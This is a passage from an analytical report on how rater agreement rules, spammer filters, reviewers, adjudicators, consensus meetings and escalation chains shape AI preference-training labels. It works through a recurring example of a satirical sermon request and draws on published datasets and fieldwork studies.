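| 4 | 35% | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | 68% |

With five raters, at least three must be on the same side. The rule keeps those three and removes the other two, so the recorded scores look unanimous. HelpSteer2 added raters only when helpfulness scores were far apart, so a sermon that divides people sharply gets five raters and stays in the dataset, while one that divides them mildly stays at three raters and is usually dropped.

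The rule also makes agreement statistics hard to interpret. NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. For the preferences, kappa was 0.489 in the raw data, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second, though no rater changed an answer. If five people chose between two options by flipping coins, at least three would match, and keeping only those three would always produce perfect agreement. High kappa after this kind of filtering is therefore weak evidence that the raters were careful.

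The better evidence for NVIDIA's approach is how well the data work. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test. The same base model scored 79.1% when trained on data from volunteers in the Open Assistant project and 73.9% when trained on an older Anthropic dataset. But the datasets differ in much more than filtering, including the quality of the answers that people rated. The test also counts only one answer in each pair as correct, so it can't measure how much the filtering narrowed the range of opinion in the data.

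In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same rules to a larger set of more than 40,000 samples. They described a spread above two as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. They also removed any sample that even one rater marked as having no valid answer. If 5% of raters would reject both answers to the sermon, this rule alone would remove it 14% of the time with three raters and 23% of the time with five. The sermon might have been removed even earlier, since NVIDIA first screened out potentially unsafe material.

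Vendors may also influence how strongly raters state their preferences. In the HelpSteer3 data, Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", while raters at Translated, which handled the multilingual part, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggested that Scale might have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, but easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. If the vendor caused it, the difference would matter because the filters use the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

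### What the discarded disagreements are about

*Diverging Preferences* examined individual judgments that the public version of HelpSteer2 had merged or left out, along with MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none. Raters diverged on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. They had significant preferences in opposite directions on 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of the MultiPref pairs.

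The researchers then coded samples of these pairs by hand for causes of disagreement, often giving a pair more than one. Length was the most common cause, present in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of those in MultiPref. Vague prompts were a cause in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers contributed to 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref, so some apparent differences in preference were probably one rater noticing a mistake that another missed. The coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6, so the percentages are rough.

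Disputes like the one over the sermon, where one answer complies and the other refuses, made up only 4% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 5% in MultiPref, or about 1% and 2% of all pairs. In MultiPref, another 20% of the disagreements concerned two different ways of refusing, and 16% involved safety. Agreement rules therefore mostly discard differences of taste, at least in general-purpose data. A dataset of sensitive requests would probably have a different mix.

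The study also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. The researchers trained some models on majority labels and others on every rater's judgment, then tested both kinds on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. In both kinds, the gap between the two answers' scores was about as wide on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where they agreed. When the researchers used that gap to identify the divided pairs, the models did slightly worse than chance.

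This qualifies the earlier calculation that delivering every rater's choice would produce a modest score gap on the sermon. A real model has to recognise which new items are divisive to predict such a gap, and these models did not. A modified model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at finding divided pairs and just as accurate at predicting individual raters' choices. It learned from every rater's judgment, so a developer training one needs the votes that majority labels leave out.

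### Removing raters who disagree too often

The rules so far discard particular judgments. A vendor can also remove a rater for disagreeing, and it has good reason to remove some of the raters who do. In the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues studied, discussed below, 15% and 19% of the raters were spammers. Leaving spammers in can badly misrepresent opinion. Suppose 60% of honest raters would comply with the sermon request, but 19% of the pool always clicks "decline". Only 49% of all answers then favour complying, so the spammers have reversed the majority. If they flip coins instead, the figure falls only to 58%.

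*Majority vote*, a 2023 help page from the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, describes how a customer can remove raters automatically. The customer decides how many matching answers count as a majority and how often a rater must match it. In one example, a rater who matches the majority less than 65% of the time over up to ten recent tasks loses access to the project. Only the customer can see the reason for the ban.

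If all ten tasks resemble the sermon and three people judge each, a rater who always complies will match the majority 84% of the time on average, and one who always declines will match it 64% of the time. After ten tasks, the rule bans 51% of the careful raters who would decline and 6% of those who would comply, so the share of raters who would decline falls from 40% to 26%. If the remaining raters vote in threes, "comply" wins 84% of the time, up from 65% before the bans.

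The effect depends on how many contested items are in one project. If eight of the ten tasks are undisputed, a careful rater can't fall below 80%, whatever their view of the sermon. Toloka also advises against using the rule for tasks with no correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" A customer who believes the guidelines imply an answer might still apply the rule to the sermon. Labelbox similarly argues that instructions imply rating criteria, so preference judgments should also be highly consistent.

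Even methods intended to protect disagreement can have this problem. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes CrowdTruth, which treats disagreement as information about an item's ambiguity. CrowdTruth's spam rule is meant to find people who disagree constantly, without penalising dissent from the majority. It works mainly by flagging raters whose agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task, and staff then check a sample by hand. But if scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of raters will be more than one standard deviation below the average on any given score. In a project with no spammers, these would be the people who agreed least with everyone else.

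*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters remove spammers or dissenters. The test needed datasets in which several people had answered each question and the known spammers' answers were still available. Only two of 22 candidates qualified. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey that asked 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform 16 questions about their experiences there, with answers on a seven-point scale. Forty of the respondents counted as spammers.

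The researchers compared three ways of scoring raters and removed the lowest scorers first. MACE is a statistical model that assumes each question has one true answer. It estimates how often each rater gives that answer and how often they instead answer from habit, such as always choosing "no". CrowdTruth scores raters by how closely they match other individuals and the group as a whole, with less weight on ambiguous items. The third method averages Cohen's kappa between each rater and every other rater. The researchers also removed raters at random for comparison.

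On DICES-350, MACE and kappa separated spammers from honest raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method ever did better than removing nobody. That baseline is fairly hard to beat because it correctly classifies all the honest raters, who made up 85% of one group and 81% of the other.

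As the filters removed more raters, they often removed honest ones who disagreed with the rest. The range of answers generally narrowed, most sharply under CrowdTruth, and the average answer moved away from the honest raters' average. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters by these methods.

The filters struggled because spammers did not behave as expected. Most answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When the researchers added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three methods caught them fairly well. When the artificial spammers instead always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, while MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others more often than a careful rater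 with an unusual view does, and so looks like the better rater.

Two datasets can't establish how commercial vendors' filters perform. The survey asked about personal experience rather than the quality of a chatbot's answers, and everyone in both datasets answered every question, whereas two raters at a vendor may have few items in common. The spammer labels could also be wrong, since they were based on attention checks, behaviour and manual review. Even if a filter removed only spammers, the 5% limit would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in one dataset and 30 of the 40 in the other. Vendors would need other ways to find the rest, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at the time people spend on tasks, their past acceptance rates and their responses to test questions with unambiguous answers.

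### How many raters an item needs

Most of these rules use three to five raters, which is too few to show how opinion divides. Three raters can only produce results of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% in favour, so they can't show a 60/40 split. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined how many raters are needed to test models reliably. The researchers simulated pairs of models in which one matched human judgments better by design, then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see which combinations could detect the difference. On every dataset, at least one way of comparing models worked with 1,000 judgments or fewer, but the designs that needed the fewest judgments almost always used more than ten raters per item.

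Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise spending the budget on more items when the client wants to match the majority answer, and on more raters per item when the client wants to capture the range of opinion. They conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few.

Those simulations treated every judgment as independent, although one person rates many items and brings the same outlook to each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this and generally found that tests needed more judgments. On DICES-350, comparing models by majority answers took 5,000 judgments, with 40 raters per conversation. Some comparisons based on the full spread of answers needed only 1,000 judgments, but with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. One rater per comment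 was enough to compare majority answers on a set of social media comments. The number of raters needed per item therefore varies, even among tasks that all concern offence or safety.

These results apply to tests of models, and training data may need fewer raters per item because a model can learn from many similar examples. Forty raters for each of HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs would have required about 427,000 sets of ratings, compared with about 36,000 at the project's average of 3.41 raters. A cheaper option is to add raters only for items on which the first few disagree, and to deliver everyone's answers. HelpSteer2 added two raters when the first three were far apart, but its published rule then kept only the three ratings that agreed most.

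## Reviewers and adjudicators who change labels

Agreement rules decide the satirical sermon's label by counting votes, so the person who sets the rule never has to read the sermon. Many projects also let a reviewer read a finished judgment and override it. This can correct the mistake of a rater who misread the prompt. With the sermon, it can also replace the raters' views of religious mockery with the reviewer's own, and the resulting label looks the same in both cases.

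### Four arrangements

Reviewers see every item and the rater's work on it, while auditors see the same material for only a sample of items. Adjudicators see only the disputed items, usually with the conflicting labels attached and sometimes with the raters' reasons. In a consensus meeting, raters who disagree must talk until they settle on one label, with no separate checker.

A rater can argue back in a meeting. Under the other arrangements, the rater may get an explanation or a chance to write down reasons beforehand, but published procedures rarely include a formal right of appeal.

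We can calculate each arrangement's direct effect on the sermon. Let q be the share of raters who favour complying (60%), and a the chance that the checker does.

If a reviewer replaces every label they disagree with, the raters' choices don't affect the final labels, and the chance of a complying label is a, the chance that the reviewer would choose one. Real reviewers probably let some labels stand that they wouldn't have chosen. If they override only a share r of the labels they disagree with, the chance is (1 − r)q + ra, where q is the chance that a rater chooses a complying label. For example, if 60% of the raters' labels comply, a reviewer who would always decline but overrides only a quarter of the complying labels reduces that share to 45%.

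If an auditor samples a share s of the items and overrides labels freely, the chance is (1 − s)q + sa. A 10% audit therefore lowers the chance for the sermon from 60% to 54% if the auditor always favours declining, and raises it to 64% if the auditor always favours complying.

An adjudicator's influence depends on how often the raters disagree. If two raters each independently choose "comply" with probability q = 60%, both choose it 36% of the time (q²) and they disagree 48% of the time (2q(1 − q)). The adjudicator decides only the disagreements, choosing "comply" with probability a, so the chance of a "comply" label is q² + 2q(1 − q)a. This ranges from 36% if the adjudicator never chooses "comply" to 84% if they always do. If a is also 60%, the chance is 65%, the same as for a majority of three, because the adjudicator is then equivalent to a third rater who votes only when the first two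 disagree.

A meeting of two raters follows the adjudicator's formula, except that a becomes the chance that the rater who favours complying wins the argument.

| Arrangement | Share of sermons decided | Lowest share of "comply" labels | Highest share of "comply" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who overrides freely | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Auditor with a 10% sample | 10% | 54% | 64% |
| Adjudicator after two raters | 48% | 36% | 84% |
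| Meeting of two raters | 48% | 36% | 84% |

Adjudicators get this influence by reading only a small part of a batch. Suppose a fifth of a batch is as contested as the sermon and raters agree on everything else. The adjudicator then reads 9.6% of the batch and decides the labels for 48% of the contested items. An auditor who reads a random 9.6% of the batch would decide only 9.6% of those items, so the adjudicator has five times as much influence over them for the same workload. Sending disagreements to an adjudicator is a sensible use of scarce experts when most disagreements are mistakes, but it also lets a few people decide nearly half of the value disputes.

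### Reviewers who must approve each item

*Llama 2* describes reviewers who could veto the training material that raters produced. Meta calls them "highly skilled content managers". An approved answer had to fit the earlier dialogue, follow the instructions in the prompt and contain no writing errors. It also could not promote crime or danger, or contain sexually explicit content or offensive or abusive behaviour towards the user or other people. Reviewers could edit and approve an answer that needed only small changes to its language, structure or style. If it needed larger changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback. The paper mentions no way for raters to contest a rejection, and its account of the process doesn't say whether the reviewers worked for Meta or for a vendor.

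The sermon's guidelines don't rank helpfulness and harmlessness, but Meta told raters to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Even with that priority, the reviewer has to decide whether mocking a religious leader counts as offensive or abusive behaviour. If it does, the sermon fails. But the refusal doesn't follow the prompt's instructions, so a reviewer who applied the checklist literally might reject both answers. Reviewers also have a less visible influence when they edit. If a reviewer approves the sermon but tones down the jokes as a matter of style, the model will learn from a milder satire than the rater wrote.

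A reviewer who rejects labels shifts the dataset less than one who changes them. Suppose 60% of the labels are "comply", and a reviewer who favours declining acts on half of those. If the reviewer changes them to "decline", the complying share falls to 30%. If the reviewer rejects them, it falls to 43%, whether the vendor drops the rejected items or sends them to new raters until a label passes review.

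China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It distinguishes functional data, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety data, which make its answers safer. At least one person must review and approve each piece of safety data. The English translation calls this person an "auditor", but the job is a reviewer's because it covers every item. Nobody may both label and review within the same task.

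For functional data, the standard requires a manual check of only a sample from each batch. If the sample contains inaccurate content, the provider must have the whole batch labelled again. If it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the provider must discard the whole batch. If a batch of 1,000 items includes ten complying sermons, and a checker who considers them unhealthy samples 100 items, there is about a 65% chance that the sample will include at least one of the sermons and the provider will have to discard all 1,000 items. A vendor who knows this has good reason to keep such sermons out.

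An earlier draft of a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), divides the work in more detail. Reviewers return poor work to the raters and refer conflicting or disputed labels to an arbitrator, who makes the final decision. Including disputed labels makes this closer to an appeal than Meta's procedure is, although the reviewer makes the referral. A supervisor does spot checks. Each correction must be recorded with the old and new content, who produced each, and when. An inspector could use those records to compare how different reviewers treat similar items, which outsiders can rarely do at a vendor.

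The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on the same day as the basic requirements. Its chapters differ somewhat from the draft's, so the roles may have changed too. The translators of the basic requirements, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far that document's stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

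On some questions, these standards leave the reviewer little to decide. The Georgetown translators note that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, so a reviewer who follows the draft applies the state's answer. Other wording leaves room for judgment. Under the basic requirements, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others. Two conscientious reviewers could disagree about whether a request to mock a religious leader is obvious enough to refuse.

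Requiring more approvals can also push labels in one direction. Suppose reviewers always approve a refusal, but each has only a 60% chance of approving the sermon. With one reviewer, complying labels make up 47% of the approved data. If two reviewers must both approve, that share falls to 35%. This can happen even if neither reviewer is stricter than the raters, because reviewers who veto only harmful content never remove a refusal.

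### Audits and anticipation

An audit has a small direct effect because auditors don't read most labels. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training models to detect unsafe content, project leads rejudged a random 15% of completed questions two or three times a week, and often checked 20 to 30%. In the sermon example, auditing 15% of the labels could move the complying share to anywhere between 51% and 66%. Auditing 30% could move it to anywhere between 42% and 72%.

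But the leads also sent their corrections to the raters, with short explanations that referred to the guidelines. Between batches, raters had at least one eight-hour day to correct their own earlier work. They learned ways to do this in training, such as searching the data for keywords. A rater who learned that the leads had changed one sermon from "comply" to "decline" could find and change the others. The project told raters not to look at one another's work, so they made their corrections independently of each other, though the leads could still influence them. The leads were always available for questions or a meeting, so raters could at least object informally.

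Raters may also anticipate an auditor's view the next time they see a similar item. If a share t of them adopt it, the chance of a complying label becomes (1 − s)(1 − t)q + [1 − (1 − s)(1 − t)]a. If an auditor who always favours declining checks 10% of items, and a quarter of the raters adopt that view, complying labels fall from 60% to about 40%. The overrides alone would have reduced them to 54%. The quarter is only an assumption, but a rater could learn the auditor's view after labelling a few sermons. Under a 10% audit, there is an 88% chance that the auditor checks at least one of a rater's first 20.

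Raters have more reason to anticipate reviewers' judgments when audits affect their work. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project on labelling personally identifiable information in which quality staff turned their reviews into a score for each rater. Managers used their monitoring of the work to decide whom to retrain, whom to remove and who should get more tasks. Whether a passage contains a phone number is mostly a matter of fact, so a low score there probably reflects mistakes. If a project scored raters the same way on the sermon, those who wanted more work would have a reason to learn the reviewer's taste.

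Override counts are hard to interpret because raters can learn to anticipate the auditor's decisions. An auditor who favours declining will at first override the labels on 60% of the sermons in the sample. If every rater then adopts the auditor's view, the overrides stop and the project's records show perfect work. The records would look the same if the raters had instead come to understand a badly worded rule.

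### What reaches an adjudicator

Someone has to decide what counts as a disagreement before an adjudicator can resolve it. In the personal-data project, two raters worked independently. During the pilot, quality staff checked all the flagged cases, whatever the level of agreement. Later, a task went to arbitration only if the raters' agreement on it fell below 85%. This rule saves work, but it does not send smaller differences to arbitration, even though they can matter.

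Google DeepMind's rule for handling disagreements between raters has a more visible gap. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people try to provoke a chatbot into breaking safety rules (red teaming). Two raters then judged each dialogue on a four-step scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. But if the raters chose the two middle steps, one leaning towards "broken" and the other towards "not broken", they disagreed about the verdict but were only one step apart, so the dialogue didn't go to a third person.

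The dataset keeps all three ratings, so the arbitrator adds a judgment without erasing the others. How much that judgment counts depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Suppose the two raters chose opposite ends of the scale. The arbitrator's rating decides the result if the developer takes the median, but if the developer takes the average, changing that rating from one end to the other moves the result by only one step.

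Weidinger and colleagues considered the arbitrators' explanations thoughtful. Arbitrators typically weighed both raters' arguments and often identified the term in dispute, such as "promoting" when the raters disagreed about whether a fictional story could promote hatred. The same question would come up with the sermon. Some of these disputes arose because raters read the instructions differently.

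The project also chose arbitrators by background. For hate speech and stereotypes, both raters and arbitrators normally belonged to the targeted group. In a comparison that deliberately included outsiders as raters, members of the targeted group judged the hate-speech rule broken in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. On stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something a user had said. Both are reasonable readings of a rule against hate speech, so choosing an arbitrator partly means choosing between them.

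Suppose two raters each had a 41% chance of finding a violation of the hate-speech rule, and an adjudicator settled every split. Raising the adjudicator's chance from 41% to 50% would raise the final share of violations by only about four points. A difference between groups therefore has less effect when only the adjudicator changes than when all the raters do. An adjudicator with firmer views than the average member of either group could have a much larger effect.

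### What experts did to the labels

The available measurements of expert adjudication come from research datasets rather than vendors. One of these datasets, described in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, mostly concerned values. Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) collected 20,000 tweets from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They wanted to separate hostility towards East Asian people and institutions from legitimate criticism, partly to protect free speech. For example, they classed a statement that the Chinese Communist Party had hidden information about the virus as criticism, but as hostility if the writer added that such behaviour was "just like" the party. Other categories covered discussion of prejudice, opposition to it, and neutral tweets.

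Two trained raters from a team of 26 labelled each tweet. The raters disagreed on 4,478 tweets, or 22%. For each of these, one of two experts saw the tweet and both labels, then made the final decision, and could choose a category that neither rater had picked. The experts were doctoral students who studied extreme political behaviour and had helped write the guidelines.

Of the original labels on these disputed tweets, 34% were "neutral" and 31.6% were "hostility". After the experts adjudicated, 29% were "neutral" and 35% were "hostility". If they had chosen between each pair of labels by tossing a coin, the mix would have stayed about the same, so the change shows that they leaned toward "hostility" and away from "neutral". They produced about 150 more hostility labels than coin tosses would have, which is less than 1% of all the tweets but about 4% of the hostility labels in the final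 dataset.

Vidgen and colleagues also report that the share of tweets labeled "criticism" rose from 18.7% before adjudication to 39.4% after it, but only among the 347 tweets for which the expert chose a category that neither rater had picked. Across all the disputed tweets, the share stayed broadly stable, so the increase makes the experts look far more influential than they were overall. In the 347 cases, experts most often chose "criticism" when one rater had said "hostility" and the other had seen nothing relevant, which resembles a compromise. About 137 of the 347 tweets became criticism, almost a tenth of that category in the final dataset.

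Vidgen and colleagues see these cases as evidence that even trained raters make inappropriate decisions and that ambiguous material needs an expert. Some of the decisions do appear to have been wrong. The researchers examined 340 tweets that their trained model appeared to have misclassified, and concluded that in 58 of them the model was probably right and the human label wrong. But chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.27 on criticism, compared with 0.64 on neutral tweets. Everyone found it difficult to separate criticism from hostility, and the experts who made the final decisions had helped to define the distinction. Their decisions extended the guideline authors' view to cases that the guidelines hadn't resolved. The researchers published the original labels alongside the final ones, so later users can undo the experts' decisions.

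A comparison of totals can miss most of an expert's influence. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. This is another value question, since raters had to separate contempt for migrants from opposition to immigration policy. An expert labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the crowdworkers were unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the 39 where they were split.

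The expert did not change any labels, so these figures only suggest what adjudication would have done. A reviewer who agreed with this expert would have changed 14 of the 120 labels. An adjudicator who saw only the 39 split comments would have made 11 of those changes while reading a third of the material. The reviewer's changes would have reduced the number of hostile comments only from 38 to 36, because most would have cancelled out. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement on split comments could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

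Hakimi and colleagues used the results to defend the crowd's majority labels. The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another, which suggests that the majority captured a view they broadly shared. It doesn't show that another expert would have decided the split comments the same way. In a pilot, one crowdworker found hostility in 34% of 200 comments, and another found it in 15.5% of the same comments. The strictest rater's judgments differed most from the others' on welfare, economic competition and Ukrainian refugees, and were close to everyone else's on clear-cut comments. An adjudicator with the same outlook would change the labels mainly on those subjects, and a test made up of easy items wouldn't reveal the difference.

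Relying on a single expert can be risky even for factual questions. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked two groups to adjudicate 834 passages that might contain an error, taken from chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical experts relied on their training and judgment, while fact-checkers compared the passages with published sources. The groups agreed on 73% of the passages, only a little more than the 67% expected by chance given how often each group found errors.

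Medical experts also found errors more often than fact-checkers did, in about 84% of the passages compared with about 75%. The choice of profession therefore changed the answer to a nominally factual question. The choice of individual may matter just as much. When two fact-checkers judged the same passage, they agreed only 67% of the time, and two medical experts agreed 81% of the time. Those agreement rates come from different, smaller subsets of the passages, so they don't establish that medical experts are more consistent.

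Reading comments on a passage can also change an adjudicator's decision. In this study, medical experts first judged the passage alone, then read comments from the original raters and a language model and revised their decisions. Some found an error only after reading the comments. A comment can point out something the expert missed, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken one could mislead the expert. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they needed more research. Adjudicators also sometimes accepted missing information as an error, although the instructions hadn't asked the original raters to look for it, so part of the disagreement was about what should count as an error.

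This research also provides the best argument for letting someone overrule the raters. The original raters found only about a fifth of the errors marked in the final reference labels, whichever group adjudicated. Only a language model had flagged 389 of the 834 passages, and the medical experts must have found errors in at least 258 of those 389, even if every other passage in the pool contained one. An adjudicator who saw only disagreements between raters would have missed these. On factual work, raters who agree can share a mistake, so a reviewer who reads everything has a clear advantage. But if every rater prefers the sermon to the refusal, there may be no mistake to find, in which case a reviewer who reverses them only adds a different preference.

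### Consensus meetings

In consensus meetings, raters decide the final label themselves, but it may not reflect their original views. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that works on Google's AI products, had to resolve differing ratings in such meetings. This account relies on one worker's description, so it doesn't show how common the meetings were across the company or how they usually ended.

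If two raters meet to agree on a label for the sermon, and each is equally likely to win a disagreement, the share of labels that favour complying stays at 60%. If those who favour declining feel more strongly and win three-quarters of the disagreements, the share falls to 48%, and the majority view becomes the minority one in the data. Seniority, confidence or a shortage of time could have the same effect. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting, mentions a rater who felt pressure to work faster. Conceding may be the quickest way for such a rater to finish, whatever they think of the sermon.

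A meeting can help when raters have overlooked something. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues used one to name 20 groups of similar dialogues. Two people labelled the groups separately and disagreed about two of them. A third person looked at the two disputed groups, and all three people then discussed them until they agreed. Little was at stake in the names, and the researchers reported which groups had caused the disagreement. A vendor that asks raters to change their ratings after a meeting may keep no such record. The sermon then reaches the client with two matching labels and counts as an easy item in any agreement measure. A rater who gave way under pressure also has no original label on record to support an appeal.

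A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism. If so, a consensus meeting at GlobalLogic affects Google's test results rather than its training data. That statement still leaves room for indirect influence. If a developer compares two versions of a chatbot by their ratings and releases the one with the higher score, the outcome of such meetings may determine which version the public gets.

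## Hard cases, rule updates and the client's say

A reviewer who overrides a label on the satirical sermon changes one item, but if someone in authority answers a rater's question about it, the team begins to treat the answer as part of the guidelines, which can change every similar item that follows. Passing a hard case up in this way, which some projects call escalation, lets quality-control staff make rules the client never wrote. It also gives the client its best chance to tell those staff what it wants.

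### How an answer becomes a rule

Suppose a rater reaches the sermon in the first week of a project. The guidelines don't rank the rules on offence and refusals, so the rater asks in the team's chat channel which comes first. The team leader isn't sure and asks a quality analyst, who replies that the model should decline because the joke targets a religious leader. The team leader posts the reply in the channel and repeats it at the next meeting, and someone adds the sermon to a shared list of examples. A month later, a reviewer cites the list when marking down a rater who preferred a comic sketch about a bishop.

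By then the answer covers more than the one prompt the analyst ruled on. The ruling went onto the list as a rule about a type of prompt, and the reviewer decided that the type included sketches about bishops. The client's written guidelines haven't changed, so anyone who read only those would think the question was still open.

An early ruling affects the dataset far more than a late one. Suppose a six-week contract has the same number of sermons each week, and raters split 60 to 40 in favour of complying. At the end of the first week, the analyst rules for declining. From then on, 80% of raters follow the ruling and the rest judge as before. "Comply" labels fall from 60% to 12% for the remaining five weeks and make up 20% of the finished dataset. If the rater had asked at the end of the fifth week, "comply" labels would have made up 52%.

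*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a much more careful way to turn an answer into a rule. An expert answers questions about a label whose definition has proved ambiguous, and a language model is prompted to rewrite the label's codebook entry. Every criterion must come from what the expert said or clearly implied. The model must interpret each answer in light of the passages that caused the disagreement, quote those passages as examples, and leave open anything the expert left open. In the chat channel, nobody is responsible for keeping the analyst's answer tied to the sermon.

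Some language-model projects keep a written record of hard cases. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-like models' answers are in 47 languages, used an escalation log for difficult guideline questions and edge cases. Its expert annotators had two or three live question sessions a week, while raters from outside vendors had one. The team also compared the vendors' labels with the experts' gold labels to find systematic misreadings. An expert's interpretation could therefore reach the vendors' raters through the log, the weekly session or the label comparison.

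Rules can also change for reasons other than raters' questions. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for self-driving cars, found that requirements shift with regulation, technology, the needs of the people involved and new edge cases. Raters may not see the latest version. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, the project on personal data, only reviewers could open the platform's section for the quality rubric. If a sermon ruling went into such a section, raters would have to infer it from the feedback they received.

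### Fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) gives the most detailed account of escalation inside vendors. The researchers did fieldwork at two image-labelling companies in June and July 2019. The one in Buenos Aires paid about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also interviewed managers at three larger vendors and staff at a Berlin company that used labelled images, for a total of 24 interviews across the study.

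In Buenos Aires, raters took their questions to a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer, the question went to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to a contact at the client, who made the final decision. The chain was shorter in Sofia. Ali, a rater who also managed projects, answered questions in a Slack channel for each project and checked the raters' pictures every day. The founder, Eva, dealt with clients and did the final check.

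In one of the Sofia projects, raters outlined each damaged area in photographs of cars, named the type of damage and graded its severity. When their labels were visibly inconsistent, Ali called them into the office for what Eva called "alignment meetings". Eva thought the inconsistency came more from different interpretations than from laziness, and wanted "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The client had sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures, but Ali didn't know what the client wanted the labels for. Ali could therefore compare a borderline scratch with the examples but couldn't work out which label would suit the product.

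A project in Buenos Aires had almost no instructions. A large local company wanted vendors to analyse camera footage from a gas station, and gave several of them the same trial job so it could hire the best. The team had to count the vehicles and invent the categories. Three raters, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst called Nati watched the first hour of video together. Some of them soon lost count, so the leader suggested agreeing on categories first. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Raters then proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, which the leader and Nati approved. They also wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

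Nati said of their approach, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." The work went faster if each rater counted only one category, but then nobody could check the counts, and Nati said the client would not pay for cross-checking. Nati also thought a client who received useful quality statistics would probably buy more hours.

Raters proposed the gas-station categories and two members of staff approved them, so a different leader or analyst might well have produced a different list. Yet they were all trying to produce the list the client would want. The reviewer, Elisabeth, recalled an earlier project with clear instructions, in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client called the work "all wrong". She concluded that she had been mistaken all along, not that the client had a different view.

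Miceli and colleagues found that people at both companies mostly resolved doubts by asking a superior rather than discussing them with one another. They also found no record of who made each decision or why, and they propose that datasets include this information. Their evidence has limits, though. Whether a vehicle is a pick-up isn't a contested value question, and limited English made some of the interviews in Sofia superficial. The researchers also chose companies with traditional hierarchies because they expected decisions there to be easier to trace, so the prominence of hierarchy in the results isn't surprising.

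### Passing answers through an intermediary

More recent studies cover language-model data, though they follow individual rulings less closely. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes work at IBM from May 2024 to May 2025. Two groups of raters wrote conversations in which a chatbot uses supplied documents to answer questions, mainly for testing models. Seven raters worked inside IBM and could message or call the researchers. Another 40 worked for an outside vendor and had to send their questions through a vendor representative, who met the researchers once a week. The researchers returned their answers in a batch, and the representative could choose how to pass them on.

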